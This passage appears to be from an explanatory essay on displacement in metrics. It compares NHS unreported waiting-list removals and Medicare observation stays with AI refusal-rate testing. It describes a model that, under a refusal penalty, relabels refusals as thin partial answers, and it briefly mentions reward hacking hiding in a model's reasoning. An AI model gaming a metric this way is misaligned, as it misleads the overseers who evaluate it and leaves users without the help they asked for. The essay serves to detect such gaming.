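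### Unreported removals from the NHS waiting list

England's NHS publishes a remainder of this kind for its waiting list for non-emergency treatment. The list counts pathways, each of which is one referral of one patient. Hospitals should report a pathway as completed when treatment starts, and also when the patient declines treatment or dies, or a doctor decides against treating. Some pathways leave the list without such a report. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026) calculates their number as

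unreported removals = list at the start + new pathways − completed pathways − list at the end

They can have ordinary causes. If a hospital discovers in May that it treated a patient in March, it takes the pathway off the list but can't add it to May's completions. Deleting a duplicate has the same effect, and so does cancelling a referral because the patient missed the first appointment.

In 2025/26, 21.8 million pathways left the list, according to a written answer from the health minister Karin Smyth (*NHS: Waiting Lists*, 2026). Hospitals reported 18.6 million of them as completed, and the other 3.18 million (14.6%) were unreported removals. The list shrank by 312,463 over the year, about a tenth of the number of unreported removals, so a modest change in those removals could create or erase the headline improvement. Watson and Fisher (2025), in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming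 down*, had already worked out the number of unreported removals from public data. In May 2025, hospitals completed 86 pathways for every 100 new ones, yet the list fell.

The dispute grew sharper in March 2026. Health Foundation's *Progress* (2026) explains that NHS England had set a goal of 65% of waits within 18 weeks by that month. The share rose from 62.6% in February to 65.3% in March. NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data March 2026* (2026) reports 1,953,170 new pathways and 1,711,407 completed ones, which alone would have increased the list by about 242,000, but the list shrank. Hansard's *Waiting Lists* (2026) records the opposition spokesman putting that month's unreported removals at 350,000, or 100,000 more than in February, which would imply a fall of about 108,000.

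HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in ‘unreported removals’* cited experts who attributed most of March's improvement to a record spike in these removals. Their explanation fits the fall in the size of the list, which nearly equals the extra 100,000 removals. It is less clear that the deadline caused the spike. The Independent's *NHS waiting list falls to lowest level in almost three years* reports a similar jump in November 2025, from about 264,000 to 346,300, four months before the target fell due.

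Financial incentives may also have contributed. NHS England paid £32.5 million in 2025/26 for validation, the checks that remove pathways that no longer belong on the list. The figure comes from *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026), an annex to a letter from the Conservative MP Stuart Andrew to the statistics regulator. Providers received £33 for each pathway they closed above an agreed baseline, and at that rate the money would cover about 986,000 closures. But a hospital that records a closure in time reports it as completed, so validation and unreported removals only partly overlap. The health department says it doesn't hold the number of pathways that validation removed, so the effect of the payments is unknown.

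The government's main reply is that unreported removals are below their pre-pandemic level. NHS England's figures support this, showing that they averaged 17% of all removals before the pandemic and 14% since 2021. This is a good answer to the suggestion that unreported removals are new. It applies less well to March, when 350,000 unreported removals would have been about 17% of the total, the same as the pre-pandemic average.

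NHS England also examined 113,000 unreported removals in 2025 that had a recorded reason. Of these patients, 49% had started treatment and 11% had missed their first appointment, compared with 50% and 1% for completed pathways. These records cover less than 4% of a year's unreported removals and aren't a random sample, because they include only cases where staff entered a valid code. In linked hospital records, which give somewhat better evidence, at least 73% of unreported removals involved some outpatient or inpatient care, compared with at least 87% of completed pathways. Hospitals therefore saw most of the patients in unreported removals, but the evidence can't show how many still needed treatment.

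In March 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation kept the official accreditation of NHS England's referral to treatment (RTT) statistics but asked NHS England to publish more about unreported removals, set out steps to reduce them and analyse why pathways close (*NHS England's Referral to Treatment RTT*, 2026). It wanted the information and the steps by April, and an update on its other recommendations by August. NHS England has since added unreported removals to its published time series and planned to study the reasons in summer and autumn 2026, according to its *Referral to Treatment (RTT) Waiting Times Statistics*. In July, the regulator wrote that the statistics still did not fully show what was driving changes in the list.

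COVER's *NHS wait list sees third consecutive monthly increase* (2026) reports that the list had grown back to 7.38 million by September. NHS England's *NHS elective performance at 5-year high amid record demand* puts the share within 18 weeks at almost 66% even so. This is evidence against March's result being a one-off effect of list cleaning. However, referrals were at a record level, and new referrals raise the share because they start as short waits.

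### Best-case and worst-case bounds

When nobody knows what a residual category contains, the developer can still calculate how much it could affect the result by reporting the metric twice, once counting every residual case as a failure and once counting every one as a success. The running example gives the following rates.

| "Other" counts as | Refusals before | Refusals after | Full answers before | Full answers after |
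|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 14% | 7% | 78% | 80% |
| Success | 12% | 4% | 80% | 83% |

The gap between the two rows is simply the residual share, 2 points before tightening and 3 points after.

Refusals fell by at least 5 points (from 12% to 7%) and at most 10 (from 14% to 4%), while full answers rose by between 0 and 5 points. So refusals fell whatever "other" contains, but full answers may not have risen. These limits come from mixing the rows. Reading along each row gives ranges that are too narrow (a fall of 7 or 8 points in refusals and a rise of 2 or 3 in full answers), because it assumes that "other" contained the same kind of case both times. All these figures describe these 2,000 prompts and don't include the usual margin of error.

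The same method can be applied to the NHS target. Suppose the 100,000 extra removals in March had stayed on the list of 7.1 million. If all of them had waited longer than 18 weeks, the share within 18 weeks would have been 64.4%. If none had, it would have been 65.8%. The extra removals therefore account for at most 0.9 points of the 2.7-point rise, but the 65% target lies between the two bounds. If about 33,000 long waits were removed wrongly, keeping them on the list would have been enough for the NHS to miss the target.

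### Policies for pipeline errors

Kumar and colleagues count pipeline errors as agent failures. Of their 361 tasks, one was stopped by a provider's content filter because of a plaintext password and security-testing language on the screen, and another failed when the benchmark's own scoring code crashed. The reported success rate is 80.3% (290 of 361). Counting both errors as successes would raise it to 80.9%, so the choice hardly matters here. It would matter a great deal for the model in Beesetty's study that lost 28 of its 198 records, because counting them all as successes instead of failures would raise its rate by 14 points.

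*MM-OptBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) labels some unreadable cases "unresolved". In each of its 780 problems, a model reads text and diagrams, then writes a mathematical formulation and code to solve it. The official score comes from running the code, and code that doesn't run earns nothing, much as in CURA. The "unresolved" label is used only in a follow-up on the failures, in which the model has to extract the problem's data. If the data are wrong, the model probably misread the problem. If they are right, the error is probably in the formulation or the code. If the script can't parse the reply, Li and colleagues label the case "unresolved" and assign no cause, and the official score doesn't change.

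Counting errors as failures suits a release gate, because a model then can't pass by crashing, but leaving them unresolved suits a diagnosis, where guessing the cause would inflate that cause's share. Each cause's share then also needs to be given as a range. If 50 of 100 failures are misreadings, 30 are modelling errors and 20 are unresolved, misreadings make up between 50% and 70% of the failures.

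| Policy | Main risk when comparing two tests |
|---|---|
| Count as a failure | A repair to the pipeline looks like a better model |
| Rerun, then count as a failure | A model that causes its own timeouts gets extra attempts |
| Keep as unresolved | Readers ignore the category and compare the rest |
| Drop from the test | The score rises if hard prompts crash more often |

Counting errors as failures is conservative for a single score, but it can distort a comparison between two scores. If errors fall from 40 to 10 between two tests of 2,000 prompts because an engineer fixed a server, and the model correctly answers the 30 prompts that no longer produce errors, its success rate rises by 1.5 points even though the model hasn't changed. The developer should use the same policy for counting errors in both tests and report the number of errors of each type next to the score.

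Reruns are reasonable for faults outside the model, such as a lost connection, as long as the old and new models get the same number of attempts. Rerunning won't remove every fault, though. In the CURA test, after the filter blocked a request, the software resent it unchanged and then gave up.

### When the gap justifies an alarm

A gap between bounds justifies an alarm when the two bounds would lead to different decisions. In the running example, the refusal rate is between 4% and 7% and the release gate is still 6%, so it is unclear whether the model passed. Testing the net inflow to "other" produced only a warning, because that test covered just the 20 additional cases. The bounds cover all 60 cases in "other", including those that may have replaced cases of a different kind.

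In a comparison between two tests, the two gaps add up. Here they total 5 points, well above the materiality threshold of 2. The gap was already 2 points before the tightening, so the developer should have reduced "other" before adding the penalty.

Splitting the category quickly narrows the range of possible results, often using the logs alone. Timeouts, blank outputs and filter stops cannot be full answers, and they contain no refusal for the grader to read. Only grader failures and readable outputs that fit no category remain uncertain, which is 16 cases before tightening and 12 after. Full answers therefore rose by 1.2 to 2.6 points, so the improvement is no longer in doubt for these prompts. The new refusal rate is 4.0% to 4.6%, which passes the gate.

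But the split also shows that 48 users would have received no reply. If the gate is meant to cover everyone the model turns away or leaves without a reply, the rate is between 6.4% and 7.0%, and the model fails. More data would not settle whether the gate should cover both groups, so the developer has to decide that, preferably before the test.

Sampling helps when the category is too large to read in full. In live traffic with 200,000 outputs a week, a 3% residual category contains 6,000 cases. If someone reads a random 200 and finds 150 failures, the estimated failure share in the category is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 69% to 81%. This reduces the uncertainty in the overall metric from 3 points to less than 0.4.

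The sample has to be random, unlike the NHS records that happened to include a reason, and it has to include the cases with no stored output. A reader can't judge a missing output, so unless a rerun recovers it, the case should stay between the bounds. If one kind of case keeps appearing, as blank outputs do here, the developer should define it, give it its own row, and relabel the baseline outputs the same way.

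## Investigating an alarm and acting on it

In the running example, partial answers rose by 100 and triggered an alarm. The rise could come from relabelling, a change the developer wanted, or a trend unrelated to the penalty on refusals. Each calls for a different response, so someone has to look for the cause before changing the model or the claim.

### The order of the checks

Four checks narrow the possibilities.

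1. Confirm that the labels did not change. The developer runs the current grader on the stored outputs from before the tightening. If it still finds about 160 partial answers, it treats those outputs as it did before.
2. Read a random sample of the new cases under the old definition. Readers who don't know which model wrote an output decide whether it would have counted as a refusal, and whether it contains the main thing the user asked for.
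3. Compare with a group that faced no pressure. For a model, this is ideally a second training run that leaves out only the penalty.
4. See whether the units that improved most also have the largest inflow. The units can be topics, languages or successive checkpoints.

Regrading first and reading samples second saves work. Regrading takes little time with an automated grader, and if the labels have changed meaning, every later comparison mixes two definitions. Reading the sampled partial answers then shows how much harm there is to explain. If they all contain what the user wanted, a second training run is unnecessary.

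Suppose the grader finds 162 partial answers in the old outputs. Readers sample 50 of the 115 prompts that went from refusal to partial answer, and 20 of the new answers leave out the main thing the user wanted. A training run without the penalty produces 165 partial answers instead of 260. In that case, the labels are sound, some of the failures persist, and the penalty caused nearly all of the rise. Investigations are rarely this clear, particularly when nobody can run a version without the pressure.

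### Readmissions and observation stays

The best-studied dispute of this kind concerns American hospitals. In March 2010, Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program for Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. Since October 2012, Medicare has cut its payments to hospitals where more patients than expected are readmitted within 30 days of discharge. At first, the programme covered patients treated for heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia. The maximum cut began at 1% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments and later rose to 3%.

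A returning patient can also stay in hospital "under observation", a neighbouring category to readmission. The patient may be in the same ward and receive the same care, but the hospital bills the stay as outpatient treatment and the penalty measure does not count it. *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program and Observation Hospitalizations* (2021) found that 18% of the return stays for penalised conditions went uncounted in 2014 because the first stay, the return or both were observation stays.

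In 2011, Medicare raised the number of diagnoses that a hospital could report on a claim from 9 to 25. Patients then looked sicker on paper, which lowered the risk-adjusted readmission rate without any change in care. *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* (Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies that attribute to this change at least half of the fall in the rate after the readmissions programme was announced. The paper avoids the problem by using only the first nine diagnoses in every year.

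The second check is missing from this literature. The main studies used billing data, which record how a hospital classified a stay but not whether the patient needed to be admitted, so the researchers had to rely on comparisons between groups and between hospitals. A developer with stored outputs is much better placed, since anyone can read the outputs.

### Comparing patients inside and outside the penalty

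Congress asked MedPAC, the commission that advises it on Medicare, whether observation stays and emergency visits had offset the fall in readmissions. MedPAC's *Mandated report* (2018) gives the following percentage-point changes from 2010 to 2016 in the share of patients who returned within 30 days.

| Condition at the first stay | Readmissions | Readmissions and observation stays | All returns, including emergency visits |
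|---|---|---|---|
| All penalised conditions | −2.8 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| Heart attack | −3.4 | −1.7 | +0.7 |
| Heart failure | −3.3 | −2.1 | −0.2 |
| Conditions outside the programme | −2.2 | −1.5 | +0.7 |

Observation stays offset over a third of the fall for penalised conditions and half of it for heart attacks, but MedPAC concluded that the programme was not the main cause of the growth in observation stays. Observation stays and emergency visits per 100 first stays grew almost equally for penalised and other conditions. They also grew among people who had not recently been in hospital. Visits after a discharge made up 4.61% of all emergency visits in 2010 and 4.66% in 2016.

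This is good evidence of a general trend, but the conditions outside the programme are an imperfect control. The same hospitals and often the same doctors treated both groups, so a hospital that began placing returning heart patients under observation may have done the same for everyone. The comparison would then hide an effect of the penalty. An AI developer has the same problem when the control is a topic the penalty didn't cover, because training on one topic often changes a model's answers on others.

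The 30-day limit allows a sharper comparison, because only readmissions within the limit can add to a hospital's penalty, but patients who return on day 30 are otherwise probably like those who return on day 31. *The Effect Of The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2018) compared heart failure patients who returned just before and just after the limit. It found no evidence overall that the programme had affected the use of observation, but at hospitals that had avoided a penalty, observation use was 5.4% higher just before the limit.

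A jump at day 30 would be hard to explain without the penalty, so the result for those hospitals suggests that some of them used observation to avoid it. The evidence comes from one subgroup, though, and some hospitals may have avoided a penalty because they used observation more. *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program on the Duration of Observation Stays* (Albritton, Belnap and Savitz, 2017) found that observation stays at unpenalised hospitals were about an hour longer just before the limit, but the result was not statistically significant in alternative models.

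The lack of an overall jump does not rule out a general change of practice. If a hospital sends every returning patient to observation, whatever the day, the limit makes no difference to its figures. The comparison can detect only hospitals that take the date into account.

A developer can use the same design if the penalty has a cut-off. Suppose the penalty applies only to prompts that a classifier scores below 0.2 for risk. If partial answers are much more common just below 0.2 than just above it, the penalty is the likely cause. But the model's input doesn't include the score, and the model will probably respond to similar prompts in similar ways. The lack of a jump in partial answers at the cut-off would therefore be weak evidence that the penalty had no effect.

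### Comparing hospitals that improved more and less

If hospitals were replacing readmissions with observation stays, observation stays should generally have risen most at the hospitals where readmissions fell most. Zuckerman, Sheingold and colleagues tested this with data from 3,387 hospitals in *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2016). From 2007 to 2015, readmissions after treatment for the penalised conditions fell from 21.5% to 17.8%, while observation stays rose from 2.6% to 4.7%.

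Observation was already rising by 0.020 points a month before the programme existed. If that trend had continued over the 80 months between the middle of the first year and the middle of the last, it would account for about 1.6 points of the 2.1-point increase. These totals alone therefore don't show that observation replaced more than half of the lost readmissions.

The timing is also evidence against the programme being the cause. In the 30 months after its announcement, readmissions fell by about 2.6 points more than their earlier trend implied, while observation rose by only about 0.15 points more than its own trend implied. The displacement quotient for these excess changes is about −0.06.

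Within hospitals, the correlation between changes in readmissions and changes in observation stays was −0.03 (p = 0.07), which is practically zero. However, noise could have pulled the correlation towards zero. The average hospital had about 25 first stays a month for the penalised conditions, and the study appears to have compared each hospital's figures for April 2010 with those for October 2012. With 25 patients and a readmission rate of around 20%, chance alone gives the change between two months a standard error of about 11 points, while the national fall over the period was about 3 points. Changes in observation stays are even harder to measure, since such a hospital would average less than one a month after these discharges. The study gave larger hospitals more weight, which reduces the effect of this noise.

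Using data up to 2016, MedPAC found that changes in readmissions had a correlation of −0.11 with growth in observation stays alone and −0.03 with growth in observation stays and emergency visits combined. The first correlation means that growth in observation stays accounts for only about 1% of the variation in readmission changes. Both results are evidence against large-scale substitution, but neither rules it out at a minority of hospitals.

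An AI developer who compares topics has the opposite problem, because each topic's shares sum to one and a topic that loses refusals must gain in another category. With four categories and random changes of similar size, the correlation between the changes in any two categories averages −1/3 even if nothing is being relabelled. This effect is slight in the hospital data because most patients don't return. The developer can find the right benchmark by calculating the same correlation for the changes between two runs of the old model.

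### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about which question matters. *Hospital revisits within 30 days after discharge for medical conditions* (Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues, 2019) counted all return visits by patients with the three original conditions between January 2012 and October 2015. Advisory Board's *Hospitals are avoiding admitting Medicare patients to dodge financial penalties, study suggests* reports that, per 100,000 discharges, readmissions fell by 23 each month, while observation stays rose by 22 and emergency visits by 23. Over the whole period, each change comes to about one percentage point, so total returns also rose by about a point.

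In Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Revisits Have Increased Since Implementation of Program Intended to Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (2019), Wadhera argues that if better discharge planning and follow-up care had produced the whole fall in readmissions, total returns should have fallen too. Total returns are a reasonable test of whether patients were coming back less often, and they weren't. They are a weaker test of the programme's effect, because other trends may have been pushing returns up. In MedPAC's figures, total returns rose by 0.3 points for penalised conditions and 0.7 for others, so the programme may have prevented some returns. The data reported in 2019 also begin almost two years after the programme's announcement, so they can't show whether the trends were already under way.

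Wadhera also said that colleagues around the country described being "nudged" to treat returning patients in emergency departments or under observation, according to Advisory Board's summary of a Reuters report. This is direct evidence of a motive at some hospitals, but it doesn't show how many.

The 2022 study by Sabbatini and colleagues changed the definitions of both a first stay and a return. Earlier studies had followed only patients whose first stay was inpatient. The table gives the fall in the return rate, in percentage points, from the period before the announcement to the period after penalties began.

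| What counts | Penalised conditions | Comparison conditions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient stays only | 1.48 | 1.13 | 0.35 |
| Observation stays also count as returns | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Observation stays count as returns and as first stays | 0.66 | 0.76 | −0.10 |

The apparent improvement shrinks from 1.48 to 0.66 points, mostly because observation stays, the neighbouring category, now count as returns. That change alone removes more than half of the improvement, but the penalised conditions still improved more than the others. Their advantage vanishes only when observation stays also count as first stays, mainly because the comparison group's fall grew from 0.42 to 0.76 points.

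Observation stays rose from 14.1% to 21.3% of the comparison group's first stays. About 14% of observation patients returned, compared with 19% of inpatients, so the growing share of observation stays alone lowered the group's average return rate by about 0.4 percentage points. The wider definition corrects a real distortion if hospitals would once have admitted these patients, but it only dilutes the average with healthier people if hospitals would once have sent them home from the emergency department. Sabbatini and colleagues got nearly identical results from a comparison group with few observation stays, which suggests that dilution is not the whole explanation.

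Readmissions also fell by about half a point more at hospitals exempt from the programme than at those it covered. This makes it less likely that the penalties had a large effect, although the exempt hospitals include small rural and federal ones that may have changed for other reasons.

Much the same team then tested whether the programme had caused the growth in observation. In *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays*, Wright, Parrish and colleagues (2023) found that observation rose from 2.2% to 4.0% of hospital stays for the original conditions and from 4.2% to 5.8% for comparison conditions. They consider payment audits a more likely cause. Medicare's auditors were challenging short inpatient stays and identified nearly $3.65 billion in overpayments in the 2013 financial year, whereas readmission penalties came to $521 million in 2022. Billing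 a stay as observation is also an expensive way to avoid a penalty, because it can cut the hospital's payment by more than 75%.

These findings are more compatible than the headlines suggest. In *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective*, Sheehy, Locke and colleagues (2023) accept that hospitals were not broadly using observation to avoid penalties, but argue that the uncounted observation stays still distort the measure. The evidence probably best supports this view. The penalties seem to have caused little of the growth in observation, but that growth made the fall in readmissions look about twice as large as it was.

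Finding an unrelated cause removes a reason for the developer to change the training reward. But the developer must still subtract from the claimed gain any case that moved to another category and kept the original failure, whatever caused the move.

### Restating the gain

In the running example, the readers found that 40% of the sampled refusal-to-partial answers left out the main thing the user wanted. Applied to all 115, that is 46 prompts, or 2.3% of the test. Refusals fell by 8 points, so the restated gain is

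8 − 2.3 = 5.7 points

If the growth in "other" also counts as failure, the fall in refusals shrinks by another point, to 4.7 points. The developer can no longer say that refusals fell by two thirds. They fell by just under half on the first calculation and by about two fifths on the second.

The estimate of 46 relabelled cases exceeds the materiality threshold of 40, so the alarm was justified. The release gate allows refusals on at most 6% of prompts. Adding the 46 cases to the 80 remaining refusals gives 126, or 6.3%, so the model fails. But because the readers saw only 50 of the 115 answers, the true number of relabelled cases could plausibly be between 34 and 58, which would put the refusal rate between 5.7% and 6.9%. Reading the other 65 answers would take an afternoon and is well worth doing, because it would remove the sampling error.

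The restated figures depend on several assumptions:

- An answer without the main content is as bad as a refusal, and an answer with it is no failure at all. If the developer gave the omissions half the weight of a refusal, the first figure would be about 6.9 points.
- Only former refusals need correcting. The calculation treats the 45 prompts that went from full to partial answers as cancelling the 50 that went the other way, and ignores the 8 that went from partial answers to refusals. If 40% of all partial answers lacked the main content both before and after, a calculation from the totals would give a gain of 6.0 points.
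- The net growth of 20 in "other" is the right number to subtract. Subtracting the 26 additional blank outputs instead would leave 4.4 points.
- The penalty caused the changes. The training run without it supports this, but a single run can't show how much the results vary from one run to the next.

A developer who publishes the restated gain should publish these choices with it. The range from 4.4 to 6.9 points comes almost entirely from decisions about what to count, and a larger test set wouldn't narrow it.

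### Choosing a response

If nearly all the new partial answers had contained the main content, the developer could accept the inflow as intended, record the reason and reset the baseline. In the running example, that response suits about 69 of the 115 answers. The other 46 need further action, so one alarm can lead to more than one response.

The easiest of these is to publish the neighbouring category next to the metric, as the NHS does with palliative care coding. This suits an inflow whose cause is still disputed, because nobody has to decide how bad the new cases are. It also gives people little reason to manipulate the neighbouring category, so its figure is more likely to stay accurate. But people can still quote the headline figure and ignore the one beside it.

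A wider metric can keep cases in the count when they are moved to a neighbouring category. In 2017, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began publishing a measure called excess days in acute care. It adds up the days that patients spend in emergency departments, under observation or readmitted in the 30 days after discharge, and compares the total with the expected number. Moving a patient from readmission to observation therefore no longer removes the stay from the count. Counting days also gives a long return more weight than a short one.

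CMS is still extending this approach. In April, CMS (2026) proposed a version for diabetes patients, and in July it adopted another excess-days measure in its programme that pays hospitals for reporting data. CMS also reports that an expert panel discussed a version for outpatient care in the spring. However, Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues (2025) note in *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* that the readmission penalty still counts only inpatient readmissions. In the Wisconsin health system they studied, 27% of return visits between 2015 and 2023 were emergency visits or observation stays.

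One obstacle is fairness, because Medicare would be treating observation as an inpatient stay when it sets penalties but not when it pays the hospital, as Sheehy and colleagues point out. A wider measure also has its own neighbouring categories. National Quality Forum (2021) discusses the possibility that hospitals would keep patients longer during the first stay, which the measure doesn't count. That might be good care if the patient isn't ready to leave, but otherwise it might only move days out of the count.

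For the refusal test, the equivalent is a single rate, the share of harmless prompts for which the user doesn't get the main thing they asked for, whether the output is a refusal, an evasive reply, a thin partial answer or a blank. Rewording a refusal wouldn't lower this rate. The developer should also keep publishing the rate for each kind of failure, because the combined rate doesn't show which kind changed. The grader also needs the list of core content for each prompt.

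Changing the training reward is the most thorough response, because it can remove the cause of the relabelling. It is also slow and expensive and creates new pressure on the model, so it should wait until the checks have established that the old reward was at fault. Removing a choice from the reward can be safer than adding another penalty. Che and colleagues did this by training the model to report its confidence instead of abstaining. For refusals, the developer could drop the penalty and reward each answer for the share of permissible core content it supplies.

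### Why rewarding the watched category moves effort again

The obvious fix, penalizing partial answers too, can move the problem elsewhere. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model in 1991 that explains why. In it, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and an employer can reward only what it can measure. Effort on one task makes effort on the others harder, so a higher reward for one draws effort away from the rest.

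A simplified version with invented numbers has three tasks for a development team: reducing refusals (t₁), making sure that answers contain the main content (t₂) and checking that the content is accurate (t₃). The team cares somewhat about all three, and the developer can add a reward a for each. The team chooses its efforts to maximise

(1 + a₁)t₁ + (1 + a₂)t₂ + (1 + a₃)t₃ − cost

where

cost = ½(t₁² + t₂² + t₃²) + ½(t₁t₂ + t₁t₃ + t₂t₃)

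The product terms in the cost make each task harder for a team that is busy with the others. At the best choice, the value of a little more effort on each task equals its extra cost. For the first task, this means 1 + a₁ = t₁ + ½(t₂ + t₃), and the other two tasks have matching equations. Solving the three equations gives the following efforts.

| Added rewards | Reducing refusals | Supplying content | Checking accuracy |
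|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 for refusals | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 for refusals and 0.5 for content | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first reward halves the effort on content, so more answers start to fall into the partial category. Rewarding content as well corrects this, but effort on accuracy then falls from 0.25 to zero. The developer now needs to watch for complete answers that are wrong.

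One solution is to reward all three tasks, but that requires a good measure of each. Without those measures, Holmström and Milgrom's analysis supports weaker rewards for the tasks that are easy to measure. Cutting the reward for refusals from 0.5 to 0.2, with no other reward, gives efforts of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, so refusals improve less but the other tasks also suffer less. In training, a developer could get a similar effect by reducing the penalty for refusals, or by removing it once refusals fall below a set level.

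The model fits a team better than a neural network, which doesn't get tired or choose how to spend its time. But training also favours whatever raises the reward, and qualities the reward doesn't measure can get worse. The prediction also depends on the tasks competing. If work on one makes another easier, rewarding the first improves both, which may be why Llama 2's full and partial refusals fell together. The developer can find out which case applies by measuring the third task before and after adding the second reward.

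### Random audits and predictable rules

Another approach is to keep the watched categories out of the reward and use them only to check the result, which gives them a better chance of remaining informative. Google's small training run illustrates the risk of including them, since the wording of the model's reasoning became a poor guide to reward hacking once training put pressure on it.

This separation is hard to maintain. A team that trains ten candidate models and releases the one with the fewest partial answers has optimized for that count, even though it was never part of the reward. If the ten candidates were equally good, the churn in the running example would make the selected one show, on average, about 12 fewer partial answers than its true level. Retesting the selected model on fresh prompts removes this bias.

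Random audits make it harder to prepare for a check. Suppose a developer has twelve categories to watch and enough staff to examine three closely each month. If it always picks the same three, the other nine are never examined closely. If it picks three at random each month, each category has a one in four chance of being chosen, and the chance that it goes unexamined for six months is 0.75⁶, or about 18%. Similarly, if 2.3% of outputs are relabelled refusals, someone who reads 100 random outputs has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one.

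Random selection also has drawbacks. A category audited only every few months has no steady baseline, so slow growth is hard to see. Teams may resent a result that seems to depend on chance. People outside the company can't confirm that the selection was random unless the developer commits to a procedure beforehand.

The hospital readmission penalty shows why predictable rules matter. Since the 2019 financial year, it has compared each hospital with others that treat a similar share of low-income patients, so the level a hospital must reach changes as the others improve. MedPAC has proposed announcing a fixed target in advance so that hospitals would know what they have to achieve. But hospitals already know that a return stops counting after 30 days, and the 2018 comparison suggests that some may have taken advantage of this.

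An audit can itself move cases into a neighbouring category. If Wright and colleagues are right, Medicare's payment auditors did more than the readmission penalty to move patients into observation, because they repeatedly challenged one kind of short stay. Similarly, an AI audit that looks only for short partial answers could encourage a team to produce longer answers with no more content.

A developer can combine the two approaches by publishing the rules but keeping the sample secret. It announces the definitions, the thresholds, the consequences of an alarm and the number of audits, but not which prompts or categories the next audit will cover. It also checks a small fixed set of categories in every audit to preserve a baseline. After each audit, it can publish the prompts if it replaces them before the next one, because published prompts may end up in a later model's training data.
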